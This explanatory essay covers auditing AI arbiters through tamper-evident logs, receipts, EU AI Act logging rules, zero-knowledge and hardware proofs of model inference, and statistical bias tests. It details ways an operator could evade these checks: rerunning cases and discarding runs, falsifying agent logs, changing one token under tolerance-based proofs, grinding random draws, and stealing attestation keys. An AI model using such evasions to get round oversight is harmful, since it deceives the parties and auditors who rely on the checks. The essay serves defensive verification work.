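Certificate Transparency is a system of public logs that record certificates as authorities issue them. Anyone may submit a certificate, and the log's operator returns a signed timestamp as a receipt. The owners of a web address can search the logs for certificates they never ordered. According to *Right to History* (2026), which proposes similar logs for AI agents, the system now protects billions of certificates.

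Its best-known success came in September 2015, when Google found in the logs a certificate for google.com that it had not requested. Thawte, an authority owned by Symantec, had issued it. Symantec dismissed the employees responsible, saying they had made it for an internal test, but further searches found many more unauthorised test certificates. Google then required Symantec to log every certificate it issued. After more failures, Google's browser, Chrome, stopped accepting certificates from Symantec's old system in 2018.

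The logs didn't prevent any of this, but they made it visible to the company with the most reason to look. They also work because browsers can reject a certificate without a signed timestamp from a log, so an authority that doesn't log its certificates makes them useless to its customers. A building contract could similarly make a ruling binding only if it comes with proof that it is in the log.

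However, Google was looking for an entry that shouldn't have been there, and it knew which certificates it had ordered. The homeowner has to worry about entries missing from the log, such as her photographs or the nine runs that the operator threw away.

### False and missing entries

A log protects an entry only after the operator writes it. If the operator records the wrong date when the photographs arrive, or never records them at all, the hashes will still match and the witnesses will still sign.

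Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that better seals can't close this gap. Applied to the homeowner, the argument compares two possible histories. In the first, the operator ran her case once and logged the run. In the second, it ran the case ten times and logged only the run that the firm won, which happened to produce the same text as the single run in the first history. The two logs are identical, including their hashes, so someone who sees only the log has to reach the same conclusion in both cases. Calling the operator honest or dishonest would be wrong in one of them, so the only conclusion that is right in both is that the log doesn't show whether the operator was honest.

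A log alone can show that no recorded entry has since disappeared, but not that the system recorded every event. Developers of logging systems don't always make this limit clear. *Mandato* (2026), which describes another system for controlling AI agents, says an auditor can verify the "completeness and integrity" of its log without trusting the operator. *Agent Flight Recorder*, by contrast, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals.

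Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested the problem on the programs that run AI agents and write their logs. They made one such program falsify its own log as it worked. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never wrote. The program's hash chain still verified in all 28 runs. Another program, SWE-agent, left gaps in its log without any interference. When the model sent several requests at once, the program refused them and logged neither the requests nor its refusal. It lost entries for this or a similar reason in 19 of 28 runs.

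Careful reading doesn't help much either. Dai and colleagues altered one place in each of 115 records and showed the altered and original versions to people, with three people judging each record. By majority vote, these readers identified 37 percent of the altered records and wrongly suspected 10 percent of the originals. One AI model did better, identifying 49 percent of the altered records and wrongly suspecting 5 percent of the originals. Another identified 85 percent but wrongly suspected 42 percent of the originals.

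A second log worked much better. The researchers kept it outside the program, at the points where the program exchanged messages with the model and acted on its surroundings. In one set of tests, they compared the two logs using rules fixed beforehand, and detected 64 of 66 alterations with no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. An arbiter's operator has more reason to cheat than these programs did, but would also struggle to falsify a log that somebody else keeps.

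### Receipts, case numbers and second logs

The homeowner can keep part of the second log herself. When she uploads her photographs, the operator's system should immediately return a signed receipt with the case number, the hash of each file and the time. If the operator later produces a log that omits the photographs or gives a later date, she can show the receipt to anyone. Zhao points out that one well-documented exception can disprove a claim about many actions, while confirming it requires evidence about all of them. One receipt for a missing file is likewise enough to disprove the operator's claim that its log is complete.

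If an operator fails to issue a receipt, the rules could let the homeowner file with the independent body that already holds the operator's committed rules. A timestamp from an outside company would be weaker evidence, because it would prove that she had the photographs on 24 June but not that she sent them to the operator.

Consecutive case numbers make it harder for a whole case to disappear unnoticed. If the log skips from 411 to 413, the operator has to explain what happened to 412, and the homeowner holds a receipt with that number. This matters for statistics too, because an operator could make its arbiter look fairer by leaving out its most embarrassing rulings. Numbering the model's runs would achieve little, because a number helps only if someone outside has seen it, and an operator could discard a run without ever numbering it.

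The developer that hosts the model may have the best second log of the runs. If the operator rents its model, every run passes through the developer's servers, and the developer's records could show whether the homeowner's file arrived once or ten times. In the tests by Dai and colleagues, the provider's stored copies of the model calls matched the researchers' log byte for byte. But the operator could hide extra runs by using another account, and the developer may not want to embarrass a paying customer. If the operator runs the model on its own machines, nobody else sees the runs. An agreed seed then protects the homeowner better than a log, because most extra runs would produce the same ruling.

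A receipt does not show that the evidence itself is genuine. If the firm forges a completion certificate, the log will preserve the forgery unchanged. The International Bar Association warns that AI can now produce convincing emails, images and recordings. Its *Portable integrity* recommends that tribunals check hashes, but also ask where important material came from and whether independent sources confirm it. Some events also leave no trace in any log, such as a phone call in which the firm's manager asks the human reviewer for a favour.

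### A provenance dossier for the courts

If the losing side refuses to pay, the winner has to ask a court to enforce the ruling, and the court may want to know what the AI did. *The Algorithmic Arbitrator*, a 2026 article in the *Journal of International Arbitration*, proposes a standard set of documents to show this. The article deals with awards under the New York Convention, the 1958 treaty under which courts enforce foreign arbitral awards and may refuse only on limited grounds, such as that a party had no chance to present its case.

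The article calls these documents an AI Usage and Provenance Dossier. They would identify the tools and their versions, list each file with its hash (a hash manifest), and include sealed logs and reports of exceptions, such as a crash followed by a second run. They would also state which parts of the AI's reasoning nobody can explain. The level of detail would be proportionate. The court could apply the existing grounds for refusal without judging the dispute again.

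The dossier is meant both for arbitrations in which a human remains fully responsible for the award and for those in which a certified AI system decides. The article recommends AI-decided arbitration only for small pilots with highly structured, low-value disputes that arise in large numbers. The parties would have to consent explicitly, the system's configuration would stay frozen, and a human would check that the process was lawful and fair. The homeowner's dispute might meet the value and volume criteria, but an arbitration clause in a roofing contract is a weak form of explicit consent.

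The article lists omissions from the log among the practical threats, and says that cryptographic records give evidence of tampering with recorded steps, "not guarantees of correctness or completeness". The exception reports are probably the weakest evidence, because an operator that discards nine runs is unlikely to report them. A court would learn more by comparing the list of hashes with the receipts the parties hold.

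### The duty to keep logs in EU law

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) confirm that this category can include AI used in arbitration. A system is high-risk if it is meant to help a dispute resolution body research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to the facts, and the outcome has legal effects for the parties, as arbitral awards generally do. An outcome that binds only one side, such as the trader in a consumer dispute, is enough. AI used in mediation that ends in a voluntary agreement is usually not high-risk.

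The classification depends on what the system is for, so adding a human doesn't change it. The European Commission's guidelines give no exemption to AI that drafts decisions in small claims, and they apply their examples for courts to arbitration too. A system like the AI Arbitrator, which drafts awards for a human to sign, would therefore probably count as high-risk if its provider offered it in the EU. The guidelines aren't binding yet. EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026), a newsletter, reported that the final version was due by the end of 2026.

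The logging duty doesn't apply yet either. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for this group of systems, partly because the technical standards were late. According to Zhao, in September 2026 an international standard on AI logging was in its final draft and a European one was awaiting approval. Most private systems already in service when the duty takes effect will have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. This gives operators a reason to launch early and describe later upgrades as minor.

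Zhao's main criticism of Article 12 is that it doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim or who should write them. On the article's wording alone, an operator could comply by keeping a log that it alone writes and stores, and that it can edit at any time.

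## Checking a ruling made by a secret model

Rerunning the homeowner's case requires the model's weights, which the operator, or the developer it rents the model from, may refuse to share. A zero-knowledge proof would let the homeowner check the ruling without the weights. Such a proof shows that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data.

### What makes a proof zero-knowledge

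A prover, who knows the hidden data, tries to convince a checker, who doesn't. Their exchange is a zero-knowledge proof if it has these properties:

1. **Completeness.** If the statement is true and the prover follows the method, the checker accepts.
2. **Soundness.** If the statement is false, no prover with a feasible amount of computing power can make the checker accept, except with a tiny probability.
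3. **Zero knowledge.** The checker could have produced everything she sees without the prover. More exactly, a program that doesn't have the hidden data can write records of the exchange that nobody can feasibly tell apart from real ones.

Suppose two roof tiles look identical to the homeowner, but the firm says they are different makes and that it can tell them apart by a method it wants to keep secret. She holds the tiles behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them to the firm and asks whether she swapped. If the tiles differ, the firm always answers correctly, but if they are identical it can only guess, and its chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. She learns nothing about the firm's method, because she already knew the correct answer each time she asked.

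For the same reason, the list wouldn't convince her neighbour, who might suspect that she and the firm had made it up. Proofs about computer programs usually avoid this by replacing the coin tosses with a hash of everything the prover has committed to so far. Anyone can recompute the hash, so anyone can check the proof later. The prover also can't see a question before committing to the numbers it is about, although it can start again with different numbers to get a different question.

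A proof establishes only its exact statement. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) gives the example of a program that adds two secret numbers, with a proof that the result was 5. The numbers might be 2 and 3, but they might also be 6 and 4,294,967,295, because the program's arithmetic starts again from zero after that number. The proof therefore doesn't show that both numbers were small.

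### What the operator would prove

Kroll and colleagues proposed combining such proofs with commitments. In the homeowner's case there would be three commitments: *c_R* to the decision rule, which the operator published in March, *c_x* to the case file, and *c_y* to the ruling. The operator would then prove this statement:

*I know R, x and y that open c_R, c_x and c_y, and y = A(R, x, s).*

In words, applying the committed rule to the committed file with the agreed seed *s* gives the committed ruling. The homeowner already has the file and the ruling, so she can check that *c_x* covers her photographs and that *c_y* covers the document she received. A journalist who has neither could still check that the operator followed its rule.

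This would stop the operator from swapping the model or the instructions for her case and, if the statement includes the seed, from rerunning the case with other seeds. It would do nothing about the invoice rule, because the operator could apply that rule faithfully and prove it had done so. A commitment also doesn't show that the weights belong to the model the operator advertises. Lim and Yong (2026) write in *Seal, Then Sample* that a commitment binds particular weights, "not a marketing name". Someone has to compare the committed weights with the advertised model once, before the operator uses them to decide any cases.

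A small example of matrix multiplication can show how anyone can check a huge computation without repeating it. Multiplying matrices (tables of numbers) makes up most of a language model's computation. Suppose *W* has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), *X* has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and the operator says that their product *Y* has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 51). The last number should be 50.

The checker picks two random multipliers, say 10 and 1. It multiplies the first row of *W* by 10 and the second by 1, then adds them to get (13, 24). Multiplying this row by *X* gives (233, 270). Combining the rows of *Y* in the same way gives (233, 271), so *Y* is not the product of *W* and *X*. For matrices with 5,000 rows and columns, the check takes about 75 million multiplications instead of 125 billion. If the multipliers come from a large enough range, a wrong product almost never passes.

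The checker needs *W* for this, but *W* is secret, so in a proof the operator does the mixing on the committed numbers and shows that its answers agree with the commitments. A model also has steps that aren't multiplications. For many of these, the operator proves that each input-output pair appears in a fixed table.

### How the cost fell

zkLLM, a system that Sun, Li and Zhang published in 2024, could prove the output of models with up to 13 billion parameters (weights). A proof for the largest took 803 seconds, a little over 13 minutes, on one A100 GPU. Other methods were much slower. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* mentions a 2025 preprint that gave 150 seconds per token on one processor core for a model with 8 billion parameters. At that speed, a ruling of 2,000 tokens would take three and a half days.

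*Sable* (Solberg 2026) proves a 32-billion-parameter model's run on 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, for 6.4 cents. Per parameter and token, this is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM. A run on 16,384 tokens takes 398 seconds to prove. That is long enough for the homeowner's 10,000-token file and her 2,000-token ruling, and the proof would cost about 28 cents at the same price per second. Proving all 101 runs of a majority vote would take the GPU about eleven hours and cost about $28, which an operator that charges $2,500 a case can afford.

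Sable also proves something close to what the homeowner needs proved. The proof covers every token of the reply, where the model stopped, and the random choices, which follow from a seed the server didn't pick. A checker without the weights can verify it in 19 seconds on one processor core.

It has two drawbacks, though. Rounding can make an ordinary model's output vary between runs, but a proof needs arithmetic with only one right answer, so Solberg converts the model into a version that uses whole numbers throughout. (The arithmetic starts again from zero at about two billion, much as in the sum above, so the proof must also show that no total ever got that far. Otherwise an operator could change the computation and still pass.)

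The whole-number version is a slightly different model. Its most probable next token matches the original's at 86.3 percent of positions in a standard test text, so the two would soon write different rulings. On tests of knowledge and school mathematics, whole-number versions of two other models scored only 1.4 to 1.7 points lower than the originals. But one of them began 527 of 1,319 mathematics answers in a step-by-step style, compared with 92 for the original.

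None of this is unfair to the homeowner if the operator commits to the whole-number version and uses it for every customer. That version is then the decision rule, and any test of accuracy or bias has to be run on it, because results for the original don't carry over. Unlike the original, it also prevents rounding from changing the result of an honest rerun.

The second drawback is that Sable isn't zero-knowledge. Each proof reveals a little about the weights, and Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal them completely. If the operator proved 101 runs separately in each case, it would reach that number after 188 cases, and the firm alone sends it 200 a year. Solberg therefore recommends the present version for models whose weights are already public.

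### FlashProve

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2 November 2026) introduces FlashProve, a system that hides a model's weights. Anthropic built it with researchers from EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare.

The developer first publishes a commitment to the weights. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that this takes about 39 minutes and that the commitment can then be used for about 16 million requests. The developer proves each request separately, after the model has answered. Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a public model with 400 billion parameters that uses about 17 billion of them for each token. One H100 GPU proved about 110 tokens a second when it handled 24 requests together. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports a speed of 17 tokens a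 second for a single request.

Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, reports that the one previous proof of this model took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens, while FlashProve at full speed needs about nine seconds. Proving still takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as running the model. The checker downloads about 19 megabytes per request and needs 17 seconds on an ordinary processor.

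The homeowner couldn't use FlashProve for her ruling yet. A request can't be longer than 1,024 tokens, about a tenth of her file. By default, a proof covers a single token and shows that it is the committed model's most probable continuation of the text before it. Solberg describes an optional setting that checks every token of a reply, but by a looser standard. That setting also accepts a reply that somebody has cut short, so if the last paragraph of the ruling awarded the homeowner interest on her money, the operator could delete that paragraph and the proof would still pass.

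Solberg says that FlashProve doesn't check random sampling at all, but Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, says it can prove replies generated with a fixed seed. Song also points out that FlashProve doesn't support hidden instructions. The checker has to know the model's whole input, so the operator would have to show her the instructions or leave them out of the proof.

If the first word of an arbiter's ruling named the winner, the operator could use a proof that covers one token and leave the reasons that follow unproved. But a model that has to name the winner before working through the evidence would probably make worse decisions, and its reasons might have little to do with the verdict.

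FlashProve's cryptography is unusually well checked. The team proved the protocol complete, sound and zero-knowledge in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step. But the proof doesn't show that the technical paper, the Lean version and the program people run all describe the same protocol, and Pogorelec reports that someone still has to compare them by hand. FlashProve relies on hash functions, so the homeowner's trust in it would depend on much the same mathematics as her trust in the operator's commitments.

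### Proving a random part of the work

Lim and Yong reduce the work by having the operator prove only part of the computation. They divide the computation into chunks, and the operator commits to the numbers passed from each chunk to the next before a random draw decides which chunks it must prove. The chunks that contain the prompt and the answer are always included.

For a model with 70 billion parameters, they divided the work into 163 chunks and proved the first, the last and three drawn at random from the other 161. This took 21 minutes on a large computer without GPUs. If exactly one of those 161 chunks is wrong, the chance of drawing it is 3/161, or 1.9 percent. An operator that cheated in this way in all 200 of the firm's cases would have a 98 percent chance of being caught at least once. An operator that cheated only in the homeowner's single case would almost certainly not be caught.

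The draw that decides which chunks to prove also has to come from outside the operator's control. If it comes from a hash of the operator's own commitments, the operator can change a few numbers, look at the new draw, and repeat until the draw misses the bad chunk. Lim and Yong measured this on GPT-2, a small early model, where each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds. The public random number that helps set the homeowner's seed could also be used here, as long as the source publishes a new one after the operator has committed.

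The operator's commitments cover all 163 chunks even if it proves only five, so a reviewer can demand proofs of the rest later. This suits disputes, because the operator could prove a few chunks in every case and all of them whenever a party challenges the ruling. The prototype isn't zero-knowledge, though, and like Sable it proves a whole-number version of the model.

### Proofs with a tolerance

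Song wants to leave the model as it is. In FlashProve-Next, the provider (the company that runs the model) answers requests with its ordinary software, rounding included, and records intermediate results. Afterwards it proves a random sample of steps, and each step passes if its result is off by no more than rounding could cause. The provider also commits to its hidden instructions, and the proof covers them without revealing them. Of the systems described here, this is the only one designed to hide both the weights and the instructions.

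The proof shows only that two quantities are each below a public threshold, which is one half by default. The first is the share of the computation, measured by the work involved, that falls outside the tolerance. The second is the share of generated tokens that break the rule for choosing tokens. Song acknowledges that, at the default threshold, a provider could substitute just under half of the tokens in every reply and still have its proofs accepted.

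That is less careless than it looks, because FlashProve-Next is meant for customers who worry about getting a cheaper product than they paid for. A provider that secretly uses a smaller model gets nearly every step wrong. One that stores the weights less precisely to save money got 68 percent of steps wrong in Song's measurements, and all of them under a stricter count. A provider that stays below the threshold has to do at least half of the expensive work honestly and keep both models running, so cheating would save it little money.

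The operator in the homeowner's case wants the firm to win, not to save on computing. Suppose the model is about to name the winner, and the agreed seed would make it write "homeowner". The operator changes that one word to "firm" and lets the model continue. Every later token obeys the rule, because the rule requires only that each token be what the model would write next given the text so far, and a model that has just written "firm" goes on to explain why the firm deserved to win. The operator has run all the computation and broken the rule for only one of 2,000 tokens, or 0.05 percent.

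Song excludes this kind of cheating from the design's aims. It also excludes cheating by a provider that tries different values for its own contribution to the random numbers, which amounts to rerunning the case. A stricter threshold wouldn't help enough. Lowering it from one half to one tenth raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and makes the proof about 6.6 times as much work, but still leaves room for 199 bad tokens in a ruling of 2,000. The number of samples is roughly inversely proportional to the threshold. To give the same guarantee for a single bad token in 2,000, the checker would need about 145,000 samples, so checking every token once would take far less work.

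Checking the default 105 token samples would miss a single changed token about 95 percent of the time, even if one bad sample were enough to reject a proof. A party to a dispute therefore needs an exact check of how the model chose each token, even if she tolerates some error in the arithmetic behind the choice.

FlashProve-Next is also at an early stage. Proving a reply from a model with 0.6 billion parameters took about 570 seconds, roughly 103 times as long as generating it. Song suggests that providers commit to every reply but prove only a random 1 percent of them. That might satisfy a customer with thousands of requests, but the homeowner would have a 99 percent chance of getting no proof.

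### Attestation by trusted hardware

Attestation is a chip's signed statement of which software it is running. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret key. When the operator starts the arbiter in a sealed area of the chip, the chip hashes the software it loads and signs the hash with that key. The software can then compute the commitments to the weights and instructions and sign them together with the ruling. The homeowner checks the signatures against the manufacturer's public certificate and compares the commitments with the ones in the newspaper. The sealed area encrypts its memory, so even the machine's owner shouldn't be able to read or change what happens inside.

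This method adds far less overhead than any other way to check a secret model. Song cites measurements on an H100, where the protection reduced the GPU's text output by 2.9 percent when it handled 64 requests at once and by 15.4 percent when it handled one at a time. The model doesn't have to be converted to whole numbers, and the method works with long case files. Companies are also interested in the technique for other reasons. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* announces research on using it to protect model weights and users' data.

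In return, the homeowner has to trust the chip's manufacturer, which, according to Song, must keep its master keys safe, write sound firmware (the software built into the chip), and prevent secrets from leaking through side effects such as timing. The method also works only on certain GPUs, not on the specialised AI chips that Google and Amazon design.

Researchers have extracted the secret keys that such hardware uses to sign attestations, from Intel's chips in 2018 and from newer chips in 2025. The 2025 attack required physical access to the machine, and manufacturers generally don't promise protection against physical attacks. This is a problem for the homeowner because she fears the operator, and the machine may be in the operator's own office. With a stolen key, the operator could attest to any ruling it liked, and she would see a valid signature. The hardware may still be good enough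 for a customer who fears a distant hacker.

The operator can reduce this risk by renting machines in a large data centre where it has no physical access. To cheat, it would then have to bribe or deceive the data centre's staff, which is hardly worthwhile for a dispute over $10,000 but might be for one over $100 million. The homeowner would have to trust one more company, but the firm isn't that company's best customer, so the company has less reason to favour it.

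### Comparing the methods

| Method | What a good result shows | What the homeowner must assume | Extra cost | Who learns the secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact replay | The committed rule gives this ruling on this file with this seed | Whoever reruns the case is honest and has the right files | One more run, on the same type of GPU | Whoever reruns the case |
| Attestation | A genuine chip loaded the committed software and signed this ruling | Nobody has broken the chip or stolen its key | 3 to 15 percent less output per GPU | Nobody, if the chip is secure |
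| Sampled proof (Lim and Yong) | Five of 163 chunks are correct | The cryptography is sound, and the operator couldn't predict the draw | 21 minutes for a model with 70 billion parameters | The checker may learn something about the weights |
| Proof with a tolerance (Song) | At least half of the computation and half of the tokens follow the rule | The cryptography is sound, and the limits on rounding are right | About 103 times the time of writing the reply, for a very small model | Nobody |
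| Full proof, Sable (Solberg) | Every token follows from the committed whole-number model, the input and the seed | The cryptography is sound | 41 to 50 times the time of running the model | The checker reads the instructions; the weights leak after about 19,000 proofs |
| Full proof, FlashProve (Anthropic) | One token is the committed model's most probable continuation of a short text | The cryptography is sound, and the program matches the protocol | 72 to 94 times the GPU time of running the model | The checker reads the instructions; the weights stay hidden |

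Fingerprinting is similar to replay but takes fewer resources. *TOPLOC* stores 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, or about 16 kilobytes for the homeowner's ruling. As with replay, a checker needs the weights, because she has to compare the fingerprints with her own computation.

No system yet proves everything the homeowner needs while hiding everything the operator wants to hide. Sable proves the right statement but leaks the weights, FlashProve hides the weights but covers too little text, and FlashProve-Next tolerates too much. These gaps don't look fundamental. Solberg plans to add zero knowledge to Sable and says the individual techniques are standard, although nobody has yet analysed how they would work together in such a system.

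The high cost of proofs is less of a problem for an arbiter than for a chatbot, because the operator doesn't need to prove every ruling. A whole-number model always gives the same result on the same file and seed, so the operator can wait and prove only the rulings that somebody challenges. If parties challenged 20 of the firm's 200 cases in a year, the proofs would cost less than $6 at Sable's prices. Attestation could cover the other 180. If an operator promised proofs on demand and then failed to produce one, the rules could cancel the ruling, just as they could if it refused to open a commitment.

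Proving only challenged rulings would also slow the leak of weights from Sable. At 20 proofs a year, 19,000 proofs would take 950 years. The reviewer would have to read the operator's instructions, but should do that anyway when a ruling is challenged.

An operator that rents a secret model would need the developer to convert the model to whole numbers, publish a commitment to it and produce the proofs. Anthropic describes FlashProve as "intermediate progress", not a finished product. A small arbitration business has little influence over the developer, but it could choose a model with public weights instead and keep only its instructions to the model secret. Rerunning a case would then take a GPU big enough for the model, but a laptop would probably be enough to check a proof from Sable.

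## Testing an arbiter for bias

An operator can be proven to have followed its rule even if that rule favours builders. A reviewer can find the invoice rule by reading the instructions, but to find a preference that the model picked up in training, someone has to see how the arbiter decides many cases.

### Swap tests

A swap test runs the arbiter on two versions of a case that differ only in a detail that shouldn't affect the ruling. If the arbiter rules on the merits, the side with the better evidence wins both times.

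The tester can change the names, for example by replacing the building firm's with an invented one. (Exchanging the two parties' names rarely works, because the file would then say that the homeowner had replaced the firm's roof.) She can change the order, putting the homeowner's statement before the firm's. Or she can change who the parties are, turning the operator's best customer into a roofer with one van who has never been to arbitration. She has to change nothing else. An arbiter might reasonably trust a roofer with thirty years' experience more than a beginner, so if the swap also changed the roofer's experience, a different ruling wouldn't show bias.

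The invoice rule would pass all these tests, because it favours builders whatever they are called and whoever speaks first. To detect it, the tester has to swap the two sides' evidence, for example by writing a case in which the customer relies on an invoice alone, perhaps from a second roofer who repaired the leak, and the builder relies on photographs. If the arbiter accepts invoices from builders but requires an engineer's report before it accepts one from a customer, it is treating the two sides differently, which may or may not be allowed, depending on the law.

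### Counting the rulings that change

Changing a name in the file is much like changing the random seed, so a few rulings will change by chance. These chance changes should help the firm about as often as they hurt it, and the sign test relies on this.

Suppose an auditor takes 200 of the firm's cases and runs each one twice, once with the firm's real name and once with an invented one. In 186 cases the same side wins both times. In the other 14 the ruling changes, and in 11 of those the firm wins only under its real name. If the name made no difference, each of the 14 changes would be like the toss of a fair coin. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 11 to 3, in either direction, would then be

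*p* = 2 × (364 + 91 + 14 + 1) / 2¹⁴ ≈ 0.057

The numbers in the bracket count the ways to get 11, 12, 13 and 14 heads in 14 tosses. The factor of 2 is there because the auditor would have been just as suspicious of 11 changes against the firm. By convention, researchers usually call a result significant only if *p* is below 0.05, so this one narrowly fails.

If the auditor had tested 400 cases and found 28 changes, 22 of them for the firm, *p* would have been about 0.004. In both tests, the firm wins a net 4 percent of its cases because of its name. That is eight cases a year, worth $80,000 if each is worth about $10,000. The smaller test had too few cases to distinguish this bias from luck, and an operator that advertised it as proof of impartiality would be misleading people.

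One party with one case can't establish whether the arbiter is biased, because a single changed ruling is as likely to be chance as not. Five changes in the same direction give a *p* of 0.0625 and six give 0.031, so the auditor needs at least six to get below 0.05. If 7 percent of rulings change, as in this example, it takes about 86 cases to find six changes. If the operator let her, the homeowner could run her own file hundreds of times under each name and learn how the arbiter treats that file. But if a preference decides only one case in 25, it probably doesn't decide hers.

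The auditor also has to say in advance what she will test. *LLMs on Trial* (2025), a fairness test for AI in court cases, varies details such as the presiding judge's religion and whether the defendant has a private or a public lawyer. An auditor who tests 20 irrelevant details should expect about one to produce a p-value below 0.05 by chance. A common remedy is to divide the threshold by the number of tests. For 20 tests that gives 0.0025, and even 22 changes out of 28 wouldn't meet it. An operator that ran 20 tests and published only the reassuring ones could hide real bias.

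### An experiment on sympathy

Judges are supposed to ignore whether they like a defendant. The legal scholars Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn tested this on 31 US federal judges, and later on 91 students, using an appeal from a real war crimes case. In *Judge AI* (2026), Posner and Saran gave the same appeal to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

The experiment varied the defendant and the precedent in the case file. The defendant was either a Croat who deeply regretted the violence and went on to help lead a reconciliation commission, or a Serb who ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse. The file contained one of two real precedents, one supporting the conviction and the other supporting its reversal. GPT-4o decided each of the four versions of the case with 25 different seeds, for a total of 100 runs.

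The human judges were about 35 percentage points more likely to uphold the unpleasant defendant's conviction than the likeable one's, and the precedent had no significant effect on their decisions. GPT-4o followed the precedent, and the defendant's character had no significant effect on its decisions. When the precedent supported conviction and the defendant was likeable, GPT-4o upheld the conviction in all 25 runs, while only 40 percent of the judges did. None of the judges mentioned sympathy in their written reasons, so reading their rulings alone would not have revealed the bias.

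Posner and Saran then tried other models and settings, with mixed results. Sympathy had no effect in the seven configurations in which the model read summaries of the longest documents, as GPT-4o had to because of its limited input length. It had an effect in four of the eight in which the model read everything in full, and in one of those four the model was harder on the likeable defendant. Posner and Saran suspect that the summaries left out the subtle cues that evoke sympathy. If so, an operator could reduce bias by removing such cues from the file before the model reads it, but an auditor who tests an arbiter on summaries may pass one that is biased when it reads full files.

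The wording of the instructions mattered too. When GPT-4o was asked to assess the trial court's decision as a legal scholar, instead of deciding the appeal as a judge, the defendant's character did affect its answers. A swap test is therefore weak evidence about an arbiter's bias unless the tester uses the same instructions, settings and form of input that the arbiter is given in real cases.

Posner and Saran acknowledge that the experiment has limits. It used a single case and few judges, and remorse might be legally relevant to what the defendant had intended. The two defendants also differed in both nationality and character, so the experiment can't separate the effects of each. A second experiment, on which country's or state's law should apply to a dispute, supported the same conclusion. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*,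 the human judges gave inconsistent answers and the AI models made no mistakes.

GPT-4o ruled much as the students did, but Posner and Saran don't conclude that AI makes the better judge. They doubt that students would make better judges than professionals, who sometimes depart from a rule for good reason. An arbiter that sticks to the rules is less likely to favor the firm over the homeowner for being an old customer, but it will also apply the invoice rule when an exception would be fairer to the homeowner.

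### Who speaks first, who writes more

The order of the parties has no legal significance, so a tester can reverse it in any dispute. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) did this with 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. They chose appeals in which the real judges had disagreed and had AI models write arguments for both sides. They then asked the same or other models, in 20 set-ups, to pick a winner. Reversing the order changed the winner in 11 to 58 percent of trials, depending on the set-up.

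In most other tests, AI judges compare two pieces of text, such as chatbot answers. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) and *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) all report large order effects in these comparisons too.

| Source | What the models judged | Verdicts that changed with the order |
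|---|---|---|
| Suttle and Lillis | Arguments in 15 hard appeals | 11 to 58 percent |
| *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases* | Pairs of summaries, with no ties allowed | 24 to 53 percent |
| *When the Judge Changes* | Pairs of answers to instructions | 12 to 32 percent |
| *Are We on the Right Way* | Pairs of answers, judged by three small models | 25 to 76 percent |

Stronger models were less affected by order. Across the eight judges in *When the Judge Changes*, more accurate models had smaller order effects, with a correlation of −0.957, although this comes from one set of questions. In the appeals, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its verdict least often, in 11 percent of trials. Those changes may be due to chance, because its verdicts varied about as much when it decided the same cases repeatedly from the facts alone. The order clearly affected most of the other models.

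A model's verdicts can change with the order of the papers even if it has no consistent preference for the party it reads first or second. Eight of the 20 set-ups did have such a preference. One of Mistral's small models, for example, chose the first party only 35 percent of the time. But the set-up whose verdicts changed most often, a small OpenAI model with minimal reasoning, chose the first party 51 percent of the time. A sign test would not detect a problem with it, even though the order of the papers decided more than half of its cases. The auditor should therefore report how many verdicts changed as well as which position the changes favored.

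The same small model also seemed the hardest to sway with good advocacy. Suttle and Lillis think it couldn't tell strong arguments from weak ones. With the other models, the quality of the advocate mattered a great deal. When the most persuasive advocate faced the least persuasive, it won between 63 and over 90 percent of the time, depending on the judge, even though each argued both sides equally often. Part of this advantage is legitimate, since a good advocate finds points that a poor one misses. In eight further contests, a model argued against a copy of itself that had been given a summary of the arguments from the real case. The copy with the summary won more often in all eight, but usually by a small margin, so the wording probably mattered too. A firm with 200 cases a year can afford to polish its wording, and changing the names in a case won't reveal that advantage.

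Length can also sway a model. In *When the Judge Changes*, adding harmless filler to an answer strongly affected the weakest judge (0.55 on the paper's scale) and had a much smaller effect on the strongest (about 0.13). *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) tested models that judge images as well as text, as the homeowner's arbiter must, and found them even more sensitive to length than to order. These models also tended to give higher marks to their own writing. The firm might therefore gain an advantage if it drafts its statement with the model the arbiter runs on and the homeowner writes hers herself. Nobody seems to have measured this in disputes between parties.

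### Correcting a known bias

The simplest way to correct for the order of the statements is to run the case both ways and combine the results. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, add up the probabilities the model gives each outcome in the two orders. Suppose the arbiter gives the firm a 60 percent chance of winning when the firm's statement comes first, and 30 percent when it comes second. The average is 45 percent, so the homeowner wins. An operator that already runs every case 101 times could put each party first in about half of them without adding any runs. This cancels a preference for whoever speaks first, but not a preference for builders, which would favor the firm in every run.

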